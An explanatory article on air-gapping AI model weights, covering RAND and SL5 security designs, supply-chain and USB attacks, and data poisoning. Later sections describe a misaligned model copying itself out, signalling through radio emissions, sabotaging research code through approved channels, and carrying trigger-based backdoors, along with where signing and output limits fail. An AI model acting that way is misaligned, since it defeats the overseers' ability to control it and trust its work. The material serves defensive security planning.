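# Air-gapped central storage of AI models and uploaded minds: what isolation protects and what it does not

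## What an air gap is and what would be kept behind one

An air gap is the absence of any physical connection between two computer systems, so that data passes between them only when a person deliberately carries it. Governments and companies use air gaps to protect military and other critical systems from attack over a network. One proposal is to keep very powerful programs on a central system air-gapped from outside networks, so that nobody could reach them over the internet and they could not connect to it themselves. These programs might be trained AI models or, much more speculatively, uploaded minds, which are programs that reproduce the working of a particular person's brain.

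An air gap is a defence against outsiders who might reach the program and steal or damage it. It is much less clear how much an air gap helps against a harmful program or a dishonest keeper.

### The definition and its look-alikes

US agencies define an air gap using wording from *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007). The US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS, 2015) adopted that wording for its own glossary, which is a source for the online *Glossary* of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under this definition, the systems have no physical connection and any logical connection between them is not automated, so data crosses "only manually, under human control".

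The same definition calls an air gap an "interface". Data is supposed to cross it, slowly and carried by a person. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes the usual practice, in which a user copies files to a USB drive and carries it to the other machine. If nothing ever went in or out, nobody could update the program or get any use from it.

The definition is weak on wireless connections. In October 2022 a working group of the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and the issuers of web certificates agree on rules, considered adding the words "or wirelessly" to the first condition. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, worried that readers would think disabling wireless in software was enough. He wanted a separation that could be overcome only by physical manipulation that leaves tangible evidence, such as a cable where no cable should be. A machine with no wireless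 card would pass this test, but one with its card switched off in the settings would not. The test is stricter than the glossary's and probably better for a store that has to withstand skilled attackers.

An air gap is also only the outer boundary. Behind it there is usually an isolated network, a group of machines that connect only to each other. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, uses "air-gapped AI" for models that run on such networks. It argues that this protects the customer's secrets, since a cloud provider can see every query and Samsung's proprietary source code leaked through ChatGPT. That is a good reason for an army or a laboratory to run a model on its own premises, but it has little bearing on whether a thief could take the model and none on how the model behaves.

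Several looser arrangements go by the same name, and each leaves a path open.

A firewalled private network is the loosest of these arrangements. Huntress' *What is Air Gap Security?*, a security vendor's guide, lists "operational air gaps" that rely on firewalls, monitoring and VPNs (encrypted tunnels across a shared network) while "maintaining some connectivity". A firewall passes or blocks traffic according to rules, so one mistaken rule can let through traffic that should be blocked. This arrangement fails both of the glossary's conditions because the systems are still physically connected and permitted traffic flows between them with no person involved.

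A sandbox is a restricted environment, usually enforced by software, that limits a program's access to other systems. Developers often let the program reach one service it needs, such as a server that supplies software packages. That leaves a path to the service and to everything the service can reach. If the package server is connected to the internet, the program is one step from the internet, even though its own machine has no direct connection. The program could also escape through flaws in the software that enforces the sandbox.

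A one-way link, or data diode, is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. Huntress classifies these links as "electronic air gaps". They are much stronger than a firewall because changing the rules cannot reverse the flow of data. An inward link lets no secrets out but admits updates, including corrupted ones. An outward link keeps out an attacker's commands but lets answers and logs leave, along with anything else put into them. Both transfer data automatically, so neither meets the glossary's second condition.

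Some vendors sell clouds as "air-gapped". One of these, Google Distributed Cloud, is a package of hardware and software that needs no connection to Google's public cloud or to the internet. Racks of this kind on a customer's own premises could satisfy the definition. However, Google also offers a hosted trial that customers sign in to remotely, so it has a network path by design. Even racks on the customer's premises may still connect to the customer's own networks, so a buyer would have to ask which ones.

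The glossaries contain one more use of the term. Under NIST's entry for *logical perimeter*, a system's boundary includes everyone who receives its output "without a reliable human review", and the point of review is commonly called an "air gap". By this definition, an engineer who copies an AI model's code onto a connected machine without reading it has extended the system to that machine, regardless of how the machines are wired.

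### What the store would hold

For an AI model the valuable item is the weights, the numbers that the model has learned in training. Next to them sits the code that runs the model: it loads the weights, feeds in the input and carries out the arithmetic that produces an output. The size of the weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up:

70,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 70 gigabytes

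At two bytes per parameter, the same model takes 140 gigabytes, and at half a byte it takes 35 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes 2 terabytes. This agrees with RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights from theft, which says that frontier models (the most capable of their time) reach terabytes. A portable drive can hold any of these models. Their size still helps the defender, because a large file takes longer to leak through a low-bandwidth channel.

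According to RAND, a thief would target the weights because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that exists before training starts. Many employees have to know the architecture, and a thief might infer it from the weights, so keeping the code in a different building from the weights would add little protection. RAND also points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. The proposal therefore concerns only unreleased models.

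An uploaded mind would be a stranger thing to store than an AI model. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation need only match the outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that there is none.

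The store would have to hold at least three things, the first of which is scan data. A human brain has a volume of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres. Tracing individual connections between neurons requires a resolution of about 10 nanometres, and a cubic centimetre contains 10<sup>18</sup> cubes of that width. At two bytes per cube, a scan of the whole brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's entire digital storage came to around 16 zettabytes in 2025. Researchers have compressed brain images from electron microscopes by a factor of 128, which would bring one scan down to some 16 to 22 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes). A finished emulation might not need the raw images, but early projects would probably keep them because nobody yet knows which biological details matter.

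The second thing is a simulator, the software that computes how each neuron and synapse changes, typically in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. The third is the current state of the neurons and synapses, which stays in working memory while the simulator runs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain would need 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip with 288 gigabytes of memory, could not hold that, though it could hold four copies of the 70-gigabyte model above.

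This changing state is the main practical difference between an emulation and an AI model. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers questions, and deleting a conversation does not change them. An emulation that learned would change continually, so a saved copy would lack anything it learned after the save.

No one has emulated a human brain or mapped a whole one down to its synapses. The largest piece imaged at that resolution is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, reviewers had fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Lu and colleagues, whose work they describe, simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran at least 65 times slower than real time. The team based its connections on probabilities estimated from brain scans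 far too coarse to show a single neuron, so the simulation tested whether computers could handle the scale but did not reproduce anyone's mind.

No one can yet upload even a fruit fly. After the release of a full wiring diagram of a male fly's nervous system, hobbyists posted videos of "fly brains" playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code behind these demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies", because most of the demonstrations do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "likely a few decades away". Storing uploaded minds is therefore still hypothetical, whereas companies already hold AI weights.

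### At rest and running

A program at rest is a stored file that does nothing. Until somebody starts it, the only risks are that people steal, alter or destroy it. A running program faces the same risks, but it also takes input and produces output that has effects. An engineer may follow its advice, another machine may execute code it wrote, or the program may have its own tools for sending messages and changing files.

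Files at rest and models in use call for different degrees of isolation. A vault for files at rest could open a few times a year, with two guards watching each transfer. RAND assumes that a model in commercial use has to be online almost constantly, through an interface that receives requests from customers' programs, and accepts that this limits how far a developer can isolate it. Designs that aim for Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's five levels, therefore place the weights in a smaller, more tightly secured inner zone called a weight enclave. A government or laboratory that used a model only in-house could isolate it much further, but someone would still have to carry the model's answers out of the isolated system.

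An emulation at rest would be paused, with its state saved to a file. Whether pausing or copying it would wrong somebody is a separate question from security.

### Three aims, and a question they leave out

Security engineers traditionally have three aims. One is confidentiality, which means that only authorized people can read or copy something. A stored model loses it if, for example, an employee copies the weights to a drive and takes them home, and nobody can undo that loss. By RAND's count, a leading model's weights have already leaked at least once, and a second leak may also qualify.

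Integrity means that nobody changes the stored file without permission. Someone with write access could adjust a model's weights so that it writes code with a security flaw whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The altered file would be the same size as the original, and the model would behave normally in most tests. Its keepers could catch the change by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with one recorded earlier and kept where the intruder could not reach it.

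Availability means that a stored model or mind is there when its owners need it. If a fire destroys the only copy of a model, they have to pay to train it again. An air gap can help here. IBM's *What is an air gap?* recommends air-gapped backups for disaster recovery because an attack that spreads over the network does not reach them. This works only if there is a second copy, which strictly central storage might rule out.

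RAND deals only with confidentiality and explicitly sets aside integrity, availability and the misuse of legitimate access. But even a store that achieved confidentiality, integrity and availability would leave a fourth question, what the program itself does, because those three aims treat the program as property. A model whose weights are secret, unaltered and ready for use could still give its keepers bad advice, write code with hidden flaws, or competently help a keeper who intends harm. The CNSS glossary defines an adversary as an individual, group, organization or government. Leaving programs off that list doesn't matter for a word processor, but it is a serious omission for an AI model that plans and carries out long tasks. It is also serious for an emulation, which, if it worked, would have the motives of the person it copied.

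Sorted by how the harm comes about, there are four threats to consider.

| Threat | Example | What fails | What an air gap changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider gets in | A foreign intelligence service copies or alters the weights | Confidentiality or integrity | Removes the direct network route; deliveries, equipment and staff remain |
| The program gets out | A running model sends commands, or a copy of itself, to outside machines | Control over what the program does | Removes the automatic route; whatever people carry out remains |
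| An insider misuses it | An authorized operator has the model plan a fraud | Control over the keepers | Very little, since the operator is already inside |
| The copy is lost | Fire or sabotage destroys the only weights file | Availability | Blocks destruction over the network; cannot bring back a lost file |

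## How an isolated central store for AI models is built

Most published designs for isolated stores go back to RAND's 2024 study of how to protect model weights from theft. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The study sorts hacking operations into five classes by resources and skill, with a corresponding security level for each. Opportunistic criminals are near the bottom of the scale, and the top-priority operations of the most capable states are at the top. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, describes the two highest levels as protecting against states and as recommended for models with dangerous capabilities.

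### The attacks that an air gap removes

The study also lists 38 ways to steal weights, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. RAND included an attack if it found evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were still secret. These criteria make the list fairly reliable. RAND's ratings of who could carry out each attack are less reliable, because they are rounded averages of expert opinion and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

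An air gap stops an attack only if the attack needs a live connection from outside. If the store has no internet-facing server, nobody can break in through a flaw in one. A stolen password is almost useless to a thief abroad, who would have to get into the building to use it. RAND counts mimicry as a form of theft, in which someone asks a model many questions and trains a cheaper one on the answers. Outsiders cannot do that to a model with no public service, but they could if its owner sold access to another copy.

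An air gap blocks most network exploitation, but most other attacks remain possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which turns RAND's top level into detailed requirements, also lists insiders, supply-chain compromise, physical intrusion, side channels and adversarial inputs. An air gap does not stop a bribed engineer, a burglar, or a chip altered at the factory. A receiver in the next building could still pick up radio signals leaking from the equipment, which is one kind of side channel. An air gap blocks adversarial inputs only where outsiders would have typed them straight into the model, and researchers could still carry in a poisoned document themselves.

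### The attacker that the SL5 draft assumes

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project at the Institute for Security and Technology, published version 0.1 of its Security Level 5 standard in March 2026. Contributors included the heads of security at OpenAI and several other companies, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The draft supplements SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip features. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to Security Level 5 within six months of deciding to.

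The Institute for Security and Technology puts current best practice at AI companies below Level 5. *Security*, a talk that the research organization FAR.AI put online, mentions that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' laptops.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of anything public. The attackers would have a budget of up to $1 billion and the use of a state's infrastructure and the footholds it had built up over decades. The budget is more than five times what Google reportedly spent on training Gemini Ultra, so an attacker who only wanted a model of that class would do better to train one. An operation of this size makes sense only against a model worth far more than it cost to train. The draft's main example is a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose model could speed up the thief's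 own research. A rival state might also want to sabotage such a laboratory without stealing anything.

The same example makes the isolation affordable. RAND assumed constant online access, but Thiergart and colleagues expect a model that automates research to produce more and more of its value inside the company, where nobody needs to reach it from the internet. If they are wrong, the design becomes much harder to justify. To offer the same model to customers, a company would have to keep a second copy outside the isolated network, and a thief would have good reason to target that copy instead.

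### From the outer network to the weights

The outermost layer is an isolated network where the company develops, trains and runs its models. It can cover several sites, including remote offices. This network contains the weight enclaves, which hold the protected models and the few systems that need direct access to the weights: those for training, answering queries, fine-tuning and studying a model's internal workings. Each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another.

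Thiergart and colleagues' term for the enclaves, "air-gapped subnetworks", is misleading here. Under the glossary definition of an air gap, a person would have to carry requests and answers between an enclave and the wider network. Instead, they pass automatically through a tightly restricted, closely monitored interface. Only the gap around the whole network fits the definition.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave through that hatch, so copying out the weights would take impractically long even if every other control failed. This depends on the weights being much larger than the answers the company needs to get out. The draft does not set a figure for the limit.

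Code inside an enclave runs only if it is on an approved list. Staff must test each program and add a cryptographic signature, which the hardware can check and nobody can forge without a secret key. Programmers cannot work interactively inside an enclave by typing commands and seeing the results. The rules are looser outside the enclaves, because research would otherwise stop. The company's AI models can write and run their own experiments there in confined environments, using code that no human has fully reviewed. This keeps unreviewed code away from the weights, but puts it on the same network as the research software that the standard is also supposed to protect.

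Signing does not prevent every leak, because a chip might run a series of approved operations, each harmless alone, in an order that leaks the weights. The draft calls this a composition attack and suggests two remedies. The chip's built-in software could allow only approved sequences of operations, or the company could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these leak nothing in any combination. Current commercial chips lack a mechanism against composition attacks.

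#### Links between sites

If the isolated network covers more than one site, the draft requires at least two encryption devices in series at each connection between sites. The devices must come from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one company's product does not expose the data. Enclave traffic that leaves the secured area must also run through hardened conduit or lines with alarms, even if it is already encrypted.

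Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state, even with several good encryption devices in a row. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) similarly warn that joining data centres exposes their internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept traffic. If no one can secure long-distance links, the safest isolated network is one that fits on a single site, which would be the best argument for a central store in the literal sense.

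It would also be expensive, because developers increasingly want to train one model across several data centres. Under the draft, any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the outbound limit has to go by courier on encrypted drives. During training, groups of chips repeatedly exchange gradients, which are corrections to the weights calculated from each batch of data. If one training step took ten seconds, the groups would normally exchange gradients 8,640 times a day. The draft mentions, as speculation, a form of training in which the groups would exchange them once a day by courier. The problem is the delay rather than the volume of data, since a full set of gradients is about as large as the weights and would fit on a portable drive.

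#### Rooms, chips and people

Every machine with a network path to protected information must be in what the draft calls a Red Zone, a room built to US rules for handling the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The room has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Filters on the power supply stop an eavesdropper from inferring what the machines are doing from the current they draw. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. If an alarm goes off where protected material is accessible, guards have five minutes to respond.

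Racks that handle the weights need their own metal shielding inside the shielded room. The specification calls for 100 decibels of attenuation between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which cuts a radio signal's power by a factor of ten billion. It is not settled whether the racks need that much attenuation, or how much certification of the rooms by a company's own security chief is worth. The draft allows such certification, although a government would normally accredit the rooms.

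The weights are most exposed while the model is running, because chips have to decrypt them to compute with them. The draft therefore isolates each AI chip from the rest of its server. Data arrives encrypted, and the chip blocks the server's main processor from the chip's memory before decrypting anything. It encrypts the results before restoring the processor's access. An attacker with full control of the server would see only encrypted data. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do part of this, but their memory isolation depends on the main processor, and commercial suppliers do not promise protection against an attacker with physical access to the chip. Manufacturers have to build these features into the silicon, so a laboratory that wants them in 2029 has to request them years earlier.

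No one may be alone in a Red Zone, and sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a designated custodian. The company can enforce the approval rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's half works alone. Two-person rules make theft harder for a lone insider but not for two who cooperate, so staff are also vetted.

#### A model that is itself the threat

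Thiergart and colleagues recognize that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, might sabotage research or try to copy itself out, and they class it as a kind of insider. But version 0.1 contains no measures specific to such a model because, they argue, defences against states overlap substantially with defences against a hostile program. Later versions will probably cover such models in more detail.

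The argument that defenses against spies also work against the model itself is strong for self-copying. A hardware limit on outgoing data works the same way whether a spy or the model is sending it. The paper also mentions that an advanced model might signal to the outside by varying its equipment's radio emissions, which the shielding would block. The argument is much weaker for sabotage. A model whose job is to write research code delivers its work through an approved channel, and subtly bad code would pass through the same channel. Signing a program proves only that somebody approved it, and that person may not have understood what it did.

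### A building that only answers questions

Much of the SL5 draft's complexity comes from trying to accommodate research. A building that holds finished models and only runs them can be simpler. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes such facilities for inference, which means running a trained model to get answers. The proposal aims at Security Level 5 and names three main tools: rigorous partitioning, the one-way link, and formally verified protocols for passing messages between compartments. Partitioning divides the system into compartments so that breaking into one does not open the rest. Formal verification proves mathematically that a protocol follows its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

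Proofs of this kind are practical only for small, simple components, which is why RAND recommends minimal, purpose-built features from the overall concept down to the circuits. A proof also covers only what the specification mentions. If the specification doesn't say that message timing must reveal nothing, a verified protocol might still leak information through its timing.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) reached similar conclusions by a different method. Comer works at RAND and Young is a security consultant. They started from the losses an owner could not accept, listed the steps a data centre has to perform, and cut every step and feature it could do without. The resulting building has fixed software, no networking, few staff on site and tight limits on what may physically enter, and it offers a service that is intermittent and tolerates delay. They came to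 think of the data centre as a factory and saw limited upside in the usual approach of adding controls to a general-purpose system.

The drawbacks are serious enough that RAND recommends these buildings only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Users get limited connections and software that hardly changes, and technicians cannot come and go freely. The restriction on technicians may matter more than it seems to, because hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. A building for answering questions could be much smaller, but each repair would still bring a person and a new part across the boundary, unless the owner installed spares from the start and left failed chips in place.

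#### One query

Suppose an emergency planner wants to ask the model how to reroute hospital supplies after a flood. With RAND's compartments and one-way links, and the chip protections from the SL5 draft, the question might travel like this:

1. The planner types the question at a terminal outside the building. A one-way link carries it in.
2. A small input compartment checks the form of the message, for instance that it is plain text below a certain length, and discards anything else. The check is simple enough for engineers to verify formally. It cannot tell whether the text is an attempt to manipulate the model.
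3. The message goes in encrypted form to the compartment that holds the weights. There a chip shuts out its server, decrypts the question, computes the answer and encrypts it.
4. An output compartment passes on the finished answer, leaving out the model's intermediate reasoning, and counts how much data has left.
5. A separate one-way link carries the answer out to the planner.

Each of the two links carries data in only one direction, so an intruder who found a flaw in the input check would get nothing back along that link and would still have to get through the output compartment to learn anything. Together the links carry data both ways, so they would not stop a model from hiding something in its answers. The sender also never receives confirmation that a message arrived, and may have to send everything twice.

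An owner who wanted a true air gap could replace the links with a guard who carried in a disc of questions each morning and brought out the answers in the afternoon. That would suit Comer and Young's intermittent service, but it might be too slow for a planner preparing for an imminent flood.

#### One software update

Suppose the maker of the building's chips releases a fix for a security flaw in its driver, the program through which a server controls the chips. Under the SL5 draft, the fix would first go to a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, where staff screen everything from outside. Engineers would test and sign it, and the chips would verify the signature before running any of the new code. For the software built into the chip itself, they would also require the manufacturer's signature, checked with a key that the manufacturer put into the hardware.

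If an attacker corrupted a fix at the manufacturer before anyone signed it, the signatures would all be valid, so the store would have to rely on testing to catch it.

The owner of a building with fixed software might decide not to install a security fix at all. On an ordinary server that would be negligent. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between a flaw's publication and its first use by attackers has fallen dramatically since 2018. But in this building, an attacker would have to get through a one-way link and a verified input check to reach the flaw, and every update could bring in something hostile. It seems reasonable to save up fixes for a rare, planned overhaul, as long as the input check is as tight as its designers believe.

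#### Shrinking the building to a device

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes applying the same idea on a much smaller scale. A "secure weight module" would be a tamper-resistant device that stored the weights and did all the computing inside itself. It would have no general-purpose software, only a minimal interface for requests and answers. The agenda proposes it because the protected modes of existing processors were never built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. With such a module, security would depend less on the room and the people in it. However, someone would first have to design and manufacture the module, and buyers would have to trust the manufacturer.

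### What existing standards miss

A company that wanted to build an isolated store today would not find a finished standard for it. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge in their NIST draft, SP 800-239, which was open for public comment from July to September 2026, that AI data centres have no established security standards of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) compared widely used standards with what a single-owner data centre for training frontier models would need. It judged the standards sound for the environments they were written for, which did not include AI training.

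Conventional security inspects the traffic that enters and leaves a building. In a training cluster, the vast majority of traffic flows between the chips inside, at speeds that ordinary monitoring may not be able to handle, and the links between chips have no points where anyone could inspect it. This is a particular problem for an isolated store because, with the outer boundary closed, an intruder would have to be caught inside, where existing standards offer the least help.

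Management systems are another weak spot. Each server has a small separate processor that lets administrators monitor it, restart it and replace its built-in software remotely, independently of its operating system. These processors have a network of their own, and an intruder who reached it could spread across the whole cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating that network as the most sensitive in the building.

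The foundation also points to checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that a developer saves so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. These copies are portable, and current standards do not adequately cover who may read or alter them. So even a company that meant to keep a single central copy would produce many during training. Outside classified settings, standards also rarely require enough protection against leaking radio signals. And operators have no shared vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a training run, which makes it harder to plan a response or compare incidents.

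As a stopgap, the foundation suggested starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems and adding those that AI requires. A month later, the SL5 draft took much the same approach, but with far more demanding requirements.

NIST's draft is more general and divides an AI data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management. Isolation would shrink the access zone most, because that zone faces the outside world. Guo and Tomlinson mention physical air gaps only as an occasional way to keep training data clean and legally compliant, and note that some high-security centres can limit how fast data enters and leaves. Unlike the older standards, they count AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, as insiders alongside employees and contractors.

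The draft leaves out the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff, which NIST plans to cover separately. These are most of the targets left to an attacker who cannot get in over the network. NIST's guidelines also do not apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials approve, so they would not automatically govern the stores that governments most want to isolate.

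### Models already on disconnected systems

Governments began putting AI models on disconnected systems before any of these standards existed. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. In January 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, announced plans to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer for national security research. These announcements do not establish which models the two systems run in 2026.

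Palantir, a company that sells data software to governments, has a more recent product. Mitchell (2026) reported on 30 June, in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, that US agencies can use it to run NVIDIA's Nemotron models in air-gapped environments on their own hardware, train the models on their own data, and keep the resulting weights.

NVIDIA has already published the weights of its Nemotron models, so at first the air gap protects only the officials' questions and data. Once an agency has trained its own version, the new weights are also worth stealing, because nobody outside has them and they may have absorbed some of the secret training data. Installing a closed model such as GPT-4 on a government's system creates a different problem for its developer, because the weights are then stored in one more place, where someone else guards them.

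Much of the military's AI use does not involve disconnected systems of this kind. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February that a custom ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's AI platform, which has 3 million civilian and military users. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that at the end of August, after months of security testing, the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work. The approval does not cover classified work and is not evidence of an air gap.

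Disconnecting servers is quick, but it is not enough to reach Security Level 5 (SL5). The SL5 draft also specifies shielded rooms, specially designed chips and two people at every sensitive step. RAND believes its proposed question-answering buildings are feasible with proven technology, but in August 2026 it was still urging governments and companies to start detailed designs and prototypes.

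## What still has to cross the gap, and how fast data can leave

A store with no network connection still depends on deliveries. Its builders have to bring in chips, servers, cables and cooling equipment, then an operating system and the code that runs the model. They also need to bring in either the finished weights or, if they will train the model on site, the training data. Once the store is running, users send in questions and documents, engineers bring software fixes, and technicians bring spare parts. An attacker who cannot connect to the store can try to hide something harmful in any of these.

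The store also has to let out answers, without which it would be useless, as well as failed parts and waste. The weights are big and therefore slow to move out, which gives the defender a large advantage. Size gives no such protection against what comes in, because a very small malicious program can do great damage.

### Attacks that people carried in

The best-known attack on a disconnected site is Stuxnet, a malicious program that came to light in 2010 after damaging centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. RAND, drawing on Yahoo News reports, says the attackers set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the plant. The mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's computer. The attackers also had to target five suppliers first.

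These details come from press accounts of a secret operation, so some may be wrong. If they are roughly right, the air gap made the attack slow and expensive but did not prevent it. That helps against criminals, but much less against the attacker that the SL5 draft assumes, who has up to $1 billion and several years.

Sabotage of this kind needs only one crossing, because the program can carry its instructions with it. A thief also has to get the data back out, and most known attacks on air-gapped networks have aimed to steal data. SecurityWeek reported that the security company ESET analysed 17 sets of malicious tools that attackers had built over 15 years to communicate with air-gapped networks, four of which first appeared in 2020. All 17 used USB drives and targeted Windows. According to RAND, investigators suspected that states were behind all of them. Almost half ran automatically when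 somebody inserted the drive, and almost half could carry commands in as well as data out.

Many of these tools worked for years before anyone noticed them. The oldest, USBStealer, dates from 2005, five years before Stuxnet was discovered, but SecurityWeek notes that nobody described it publicly until 2014.

Attackers still use this method. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes how a group called GoldenJackal stole data from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, again with USB drives. *APT37 combines cloud storage and USB implants to infiltrate air-gapped systems* (Paganini, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025. A group linked to North Korea put malware on USB drives and sent its commands through an ordinary cloud storage service.

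Counts like these cover only attacks that somebody found. ESET also left out anything that did not maintain an offline channel between the isolated network and the attacker, so a chip altered at the factory would not appear in its survey. Still, a store that accepted no USB drives would have closed the route that all 17 sets of tools used, although the attackers might have looked for another.

ESET concludes that an air gap adds protection but is "not a silver bullet", because attackers can still exploit outdated systems and careless habits. Outdated systems are a problem for buildings with fixed software, whose owners may put off security fixes for years. Malware on a drive brought inside can exploit the unfixed flaws, so an owner who postpones fixes has to be stricter than usual about what people may plug in.

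### Suppliers and repairs

An attacker can also compromise equipment before the owner buys it. From the 1970s, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. According to RAND, this gave them access to dozens of countries' classified information over decades. Keeping the machines off a network would not have helped, because the weakness was inside them.

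AI chips pose the same problem. Thiergart and colleagues warn that anyone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. They want buyers to test a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, for instance to confirm that a chip refuses unsigned code. They also want critical parts physically inspected before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests.

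How much a sample proves depends on how many chips the attacker altered. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for inspecting data centres under an international agreement, gives the standard formula. If a fraction *p* of the chips has a flaw, and inspectors check *n* chips and never miss a flaw, their chance of finding at least one is:

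1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If one chip in a hundred is bad, checking 300 chips gives a 95 percent chance of catching the attack. If only one in ten thousand is bad, the chance falls to 3 percent. Sampling is therefore likely to expose a corrupt production line but unlikely to expose a single altered chip meant for one building. MIRI estimates that a more thorough inspection of ten racks would disassemble or destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

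Someone could also tamper with a good chip on its way from the factory. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study, recommends that the US government track AI components from manufacture to installation, including shipping routes and handling, to find where tampering could happen. He also suggests national reserves of critical components. A single store could similarly buy its spares at the start and lock them up, leaving fewer deliveries to intercept later.

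Software is harder to inspect because there is so much of it. The code at a leading AI laboratory can run to billions of lines, according to Nevo, and much of what any company uses comes from outside. Attackers once replaced a component of a prerelease version of PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, with a malicious one that collected sensitive data from the machines that installed it. On an isolated network, the stolen data would have had no direct way out, but a similar component could have damaged a training run. RAND doubts that popular AI toolkits would pass a strict security review, because they depend on so many other packages. Its Level 5 rules allow only software that the company wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source.

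Waiting before importing software is an easy but partial defence. In 2018 an attacker slipped code for stealing cryptocurrency into a popular JavaScript package, and people downloaded it 8 million times in the nearly two months before anyone noticed. A store that imported only software at least six months old would have avoided that version, but not Log4Shell, an accidental flaw that was in a widely used logging tool for close to a decade.

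These rules are hardest to follow during repairs, because repairs are urgent. RAND describes attackers who disrupt an important service in the hope that staff, hurrying to restore it, will connect a diagnostic device to a system that should stay isolated. Under RAND's Level 5 policy, no one may connect outside equipment to the isolated network, even if that prolongs an outage. Staff would also inspect every device on that network often, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, hidden electronics and replaced cables. They would check the cables because ordinary-looking ones with a concealed chip are on sale for $180.

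### A model that was already poisoned

Isolation preserves a model in whatever state it arrives. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data to teach the model a chosen behaviour, perhaps one that appears only after a certain trigger. If this happens before the weights enter the store, the keepers will record the digital fingerprint of a poisoned file. Later checks against that fingerprint will show that the file is unchanged, and the guards, shielding and two-person rules will protect the planted behaviour along with the rest of the model.

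A behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model needs no further contact with the attacker, because the trigger could be a date, a topic or a phrase that turns up in ordinary work. A model can also pick up an unwanted behaviour in training without any attacker, and the store will preserve that too.

An air gap limits what some hidden behaviours can achieve. A model that has learned to send data to an outside address has no network to send it over, and an attacker who needs to type in a secret phrase has no public service to type it into. But the air gap does not protect against sabotage through the model's ordinary work.

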